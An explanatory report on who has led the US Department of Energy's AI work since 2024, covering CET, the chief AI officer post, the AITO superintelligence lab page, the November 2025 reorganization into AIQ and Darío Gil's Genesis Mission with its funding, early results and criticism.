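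PolicyAI offers some support for Yang. Benes reported that the leading commercial models of 2024 did not handle the specialized language of environmental reviews very well. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had trained an open model on environmental review data, with promising early results. That model had only 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. So the example supports the case for specialized public models, but not necessarily for the enormous ones DOE wanted to build under FASST.

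Fu described the mood at CET as one of "urgency and purpose". Yang said "we're all reading the same news" about the order, but he was encouraged by Trump's plan for a National Energy Council and his choice of Chris Wright, an engineer, as energy secretary.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, but CET remained in place. DOE requested $2 million and six employees for CET in fiscal year 2026, and proposed cutting its support services from the earlier $2.43 million to $35,000. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), published that September, lists CET as one of its three authors. The plan implemented OMB guidance from April 2025, which had superseded Young's memo and replaced its two categories of risky AI with one, "high-impact".

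## Who has led DOE's AI work since January 2025

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, CET lost the order that had created it, but agencies kept their chief AI officers. The White House budget office confirmed the officers' role in April 2025 with M-25-21, a memo on speeding up the government's use of AI. The memo also called for a council where those officers would share tools and coordinate their agencies' use of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The council will expire after five years unless the budget office extends it.

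Fu still held both of DOE's AI titles when Latitude Media interviewed her for *Urgency and purpose* after the 2024 election. By mid-2025 DOE had a different chief AI officer. By the end of the year Darío Gil, a former head of research at IBM, was setting the department's direction on AI.

### Prochaska becomes chief AI officer

The new chief AI officer was Conner Prochaska, Trump's nominee to lead ARPA-E, the DOE agency that funds early-stage energy technology. FedScoop included him in its 2025 roster of federal chief AI officers. According to his LinkedIn profile, as cited in ExecutiveGov's *Dario Gil, Conner Prochaska Confirmed for Top DOE Posts*, he became a senior adviser at DOE in February 2025 and chief AI officer in May.

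The record of Prochaska's confirmation hearing on 14 May 2025 makes the second date slightly less certain. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Brightbill, Pierce, Prochaska, and Mamula Nominations* (2026), Senator Mike Lee introduces Prochaska as a senior advisor and mentions his naval decorations and his election as student body president, but not the AI job, so the appointment may have come later that month.

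Prochaska had been a Navy intelligence officer and had a law degree. He had worked at DOE before, as ARPA-E's chief of staff and as head of the office that helps bring the laboratories' inventions to market. Like Fu, he came to the post from policy and management rather than AI research.

It is unclear when Conner Prochaska left the AI post. The Senate confirmed him to ARPA-E in September 2025, in a single 51-47 vote on dozens of nominees. CES's *Conner Prochaska*, his speaker biography for a January 2026 session at the technology trade show, lists only the ARPA-E job. Such biographies are short and leave things out, so this is weak evidence that he had given up the AI post by then. In October 2026, GovCIO Media listed DOE's chief AI officer as unknown.

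Fu's move to deputy chief AI officer is even harder to date. The only evidence is GovCIO's report of her LinkedIn account, which gives no start date. She may have become deputy when Prochaska took the top job, around May 2025, which would have given a newcomer a deputy with experience of the work. But DOE does not seem to have announced the change, and there is no public explanation for it.

### A second AI office

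AITO, the office that DOE had dissolved in 2023, also came back, at least on the department's website. On a 2025 page, DOE gave AITO the mission of setting up a "Scientific Superintelligence Lab". Ritankar Das, who had recently joined as a chief technology officer for AI, was leading its development. Das had left a PhD program at Cambridge to start Titan Holdings, which built AI companies for particular industries. The other team members were two technical staff with experience at companies including Waymo and DeepMind, and a senior adviser who had run engineering firms.

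They had four plans:

- Collect and clean data from all 17 national laboratories, and change how the laboratories record experiments so that new data would flow in continuously.
- Train open-source foundation models in fields where DOE had data that nobody else had.
- Explore building a "self-driving" laboratory, in which AI and robots would run experiments to produce new data.
- Share data with leading AI companies and publish research with them.

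DOE's main example was the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of protein structures, begun in 1971, that later made AlphaFold possible.

The page looked unfinished. DOE gave the contact as "The Office of Placeholder", at the address of its energy efficiency office, and called the new venture both a lab and an "Office of Scientific Superintelligence". There is no sign of a budget. DOE also didn't explain how Das's team would divide the work with CET, which already had the job of coordinating AI across the same laboratories.

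The lab's fate and Das's later position are unknown. DOE does not seem to have announced that the lab opened or that it was cancelled. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (October 2025) lists 19 of the department's offices as advancing AI, including CET but not AITO. The list isn't entirely reliable, since it also includes the Office of Management and Budget, which belongs to the White House. Still, Gil later described much the same plans for data, models and automated laboratories without mentioning AITO or its lab, so the plans probably fared better than the office did.

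### CET's duties in October 2025

The strategy and the AI compliance plan both have October 2025 on their covers. Under the plan, CET kept a role in the Department of Energy's AI governance. The deputy secretary chaired DOE's AI Governance Board, the chief AI officer was vice-chair, and the director of CET served as its secretariat, preparing issues for decision, recording the board's decisions and reporting them to the rest of the department. CET also helped the chief information officer's staff check the annual inventory of AI uses before it went to the White House.

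DOE's plan named none of these officials. If Fu was still director of CET, she was now preparing papers for a board whose vice-chair was the chief AI officer, a post she used to hold. The chief AI officer also still decided whether to waive a safety requirement for a risky system or consider shutting the system down.

Oversight had become somewhat lighter. The board had to meet only once a year, instead of twice as the 2024 rules had required. A working group had written a checklist for spotting "high-impact" AI, and the chief information officer's staff were to ask for the checklist when DOE bought technology. Otherwise DOE relied largely on the people running each system to report it.

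Much of the work from Fu's time as chief AI officer continued. The compliance plan still mentions the pilot program to train 500 researchers that Biden had ordered. In its strategy, DOE described AI models for nuclear nonproliferation as critical for assessing the nuclear risks of companies' proprietary models, and said its cybersecurity office was leading an AI testbed at Lawrence Livermore. PermitAI, a permitting tool, could search and summarize 120,000 environmental review documents and summarize public comments, much as the PolicyAI team had intended. Nine months earlier, Trump had revoked the order behind much of this work, but DOE still had its own reasons for doing it.

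### The November 2025 reorganization

In November 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced a reorganization that created, moved or renamed many DOE offices, and said it would help the department deliver "affordable, reliable and secure American energy", FedScoop reported. According to the American Institute of Physics, CET was renamed the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. The new organization chart also has a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ).

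The chart does not show what happened to CET's staff. McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that some DOE offices appeared to be gone and that it was unclear whether staff cuts would follow. A copy of the CET web page from April 2026, five months after the reorganization, still listed Fu as director of CET. She may have kept that job under the new name, but an outdated page is weak evidence of that.

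AIQ reports to Gil, the under secretary for science. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes the office's work but does not name a head. AIQ is the program office for the Genesis Mission. Its staff are supposed to align DOE's investments, develop the workforce, make better use of shared equipment and track performance. AIQ also supports new AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, and works on strategy for combining AI with quantum and conventional computing.

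This description omits biotechnology and semiconductors, so AIQ seems to have taken over only two of CET's four technologies. The other two may have stayed with the roadmaps office, which AIQ is supposed to work closely with, but DOE has not clearly said so. Neither biotechnology nor semiconductors is among the priorities in the headline of Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy's top research priorities* (2025). AIQ did not take over all quantum work either. Gil told the House Science Committee that basic quantum research would stay in the Office of Science.

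For fiscal year 2027, DOE requested $1.2 billion for AIQ, 240 times its fiscal year 2025 request for CET. The ratio is somewhat inflated because much of AIQ's money would go to supercomputers and buildings, while CET's was for salaries and support. Congress had given AIQ no money of its own for fiscal year 2026, a problem CET had also had.

### Gil and the Genesis Mission

Gil took over the post that Fu's office had reported to. The Senate confirmed him in the same vote as Prochaska, and by late November he was also director of the Genesis Mission. Unlike Fu, he had run a large research organization. He had come to the United States from Spain as a high school exchange student, earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and spent 22 years at IBM. In 2016 his research team put the first quantum computer on the cloud for public use. He had also chaired the National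 Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation.

Gil also had more authority. CET had relied on persuasion, while he managed the Office of Science and four other offices and had the backing of a presidential order. In December 2025, he brought all 17 laboratory directors to a House hearing and said they met every week on Genesis (Gil, 2025, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*). They included the directors of NNSA's weapons laboratories, who don't report to him.

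Trump launched Genesis by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its main goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (Gil, 2025) set the laboratories a target of five years. Gil did not define scientific productivity in the letter or in his testimony, which will make it hard to say whether the mission has succeeded.

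DOE is building a platform that connects its supercomputers, AI models, scientific data and instruments. Researchers would train a model on scientific data and use it to propose an experiment. Automated equipment would then run the experiment, and the results would go back into the model. Gil called these cycles "closed loops" and expected each round to be faster and better than the last.

#### How it differs from FASST

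Much of this resembles FASST, the program Fu promoted in 2024. Under both plans, DOE would collect the laboratories' data, train scientific models on it and work with companies. Gil also made the same comparison with the Manhattan Project, but more carefully. In his letter to staff, he wrote that the government had run the original alone and in secret, while Genesis would need partners because the private sector now carries out about two-thirds of American research and development.

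Gil therefore relied more on companies. Fu had wanted DOE to develop its own leading models, while the examples Gil gave Congress were partnerships: supercomputers built with AMD, HPE, NVIDIA and Oracle, and an OpenAI model that NNSA had deployed on classified systems. Partnering is cheaper and quicker than building everything in-house, but harder to reconcile with the independence Fu wanted if DOE has to judge the safety of models from companies it depends on.

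Safety was also much less prominent. The FASST bill included research on alignment and a separate program to evaluate dangerous AI. Gil didn't discuss either in his House testimony, where the main danger he described was losing a race with China. NNSA's work on nuclear risks shows that DOE had not dropped safety, but Gil did not present it as part of Genesis.

FASST was a proposal that needed a bill Congress never passed. Genesis had no law of its own either, but it could start at once because Trump ordered it. A later president could end it just as quickly, as Trump had shown by revoking the order behind CET.

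Funding for FASST and Genesis is difficult to compare. FASST would have cost $2.4 billion a year in new funding. McKenzie noted that Trump committed no funds to Genesis in his order. Gil told the House that Congress had provided money to "kickstart" the mission in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts that money at $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA, together about 11% of FASST's annual cost. Most of the funding for research teams came from DOE's regular budget, so some of Genesis is existing research under a new name. The $1.2 billion for AIQ, if Congress approved it, would still be half of FASST's annual cost.

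#### Results and criticism

The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published on 24 November 2026, is its own account of Genesis's first year. By then Genesis had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and partners had promised or supplied $2.5 billion in tools and computing. Official research challenges had increased from 26 to 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part. Oak Ridge had a new supercomputer, Lux, running in less than a year. Brookhaven is leading a project to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day, and Idaho National Laboratory has 32 partners working on AI for designing, licensing and operating nuclear plants.

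That is fast for a government program, but apart from Lux these are mostly projects and promises, and it's too early to expect many discoveries from them. Demand from researchers is clearer, since a $293 million funding call in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. That was twice as many as any comparable DOE call according to the fact sheet, or two and a half times as many according to Gil.

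Critics have focused on the gap between these ambitions and the rest of the administration's science budget. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* in June 2026 that the goal of stronger American science was hard to reconcile with a four-decade decline in public research spending, unless the government reversed that decline. Other critics pointed to the administration's cuts to science agencies.

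Gil mostly agreed about the money. He told Axios that Congress had to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law establishing Genesis for the work to last, and that he was talking to members of both parties in both chambers. He also pointed to the record number of proposals, and Axios reported that DOE had just agreed to a $1 billion partnership with Japan. The proposals and the partnership answer the doubt about whether anyone wants the program, but not really the complaint about cuts, which came from the administration he works for.

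Staffing may be a more immediate problem. DOE, excluding NNSA, has lost over 2,700 federal employees under the second Trump administration, according to *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists with the EFI Foundation. About 65% left through a resignation program open to nearly everyone, so DOE had little say over which skills it lost. The number of grants managers fell by 47%. Hiring picked up in 2026, with 193 new employees from January to May, but more people left than joined.

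The two groups also criticized the idea that DOE could fix this by moving people between offices. They cited the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which lost 85% of its staff by June 2025, leaving about 40 people to manage a $27 billion portfolio. Moving those projects elsewhere would not bring back the people who knew them. Genesis is a higher priority and may fare better, but it still needs staff to negotiate and monitor its awards. The analysis has no separate figures for AIQ or for CET, which was small enough that losing two or three people would have mattered.

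### Fu's position in 2026

The latest evidence on Fu is GovCIO Media's list of agency AI leaders, last updated on 19 October 2026. It lists her as director of CET and deputy chief AI officer, citing her LinkedIn account for the deputy post.

This information may be out of date. People don't always update LinkedIn when they change jobs, and CET had been off the organization chart for eleven months. GovCIO's Energy entry lists Gil as director of Genesis, so its editors had revised at least part of the entry since the reorganization, but they may not have rechecked the lines about Fu. The entry is still more recent than CET's web page, and it doesn't suggest that she had left DOE.

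Her title may also have changed in a more trivial way, because in September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission now have chief SI officers, and DOE used the new term throughout its anniversary fact sheet, so a search for the current holder of Fu's old post needs to cover both terms.

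Fu's most recent public remarks of any length appear to be the ones she made to Latitude Media after the 2024 election.
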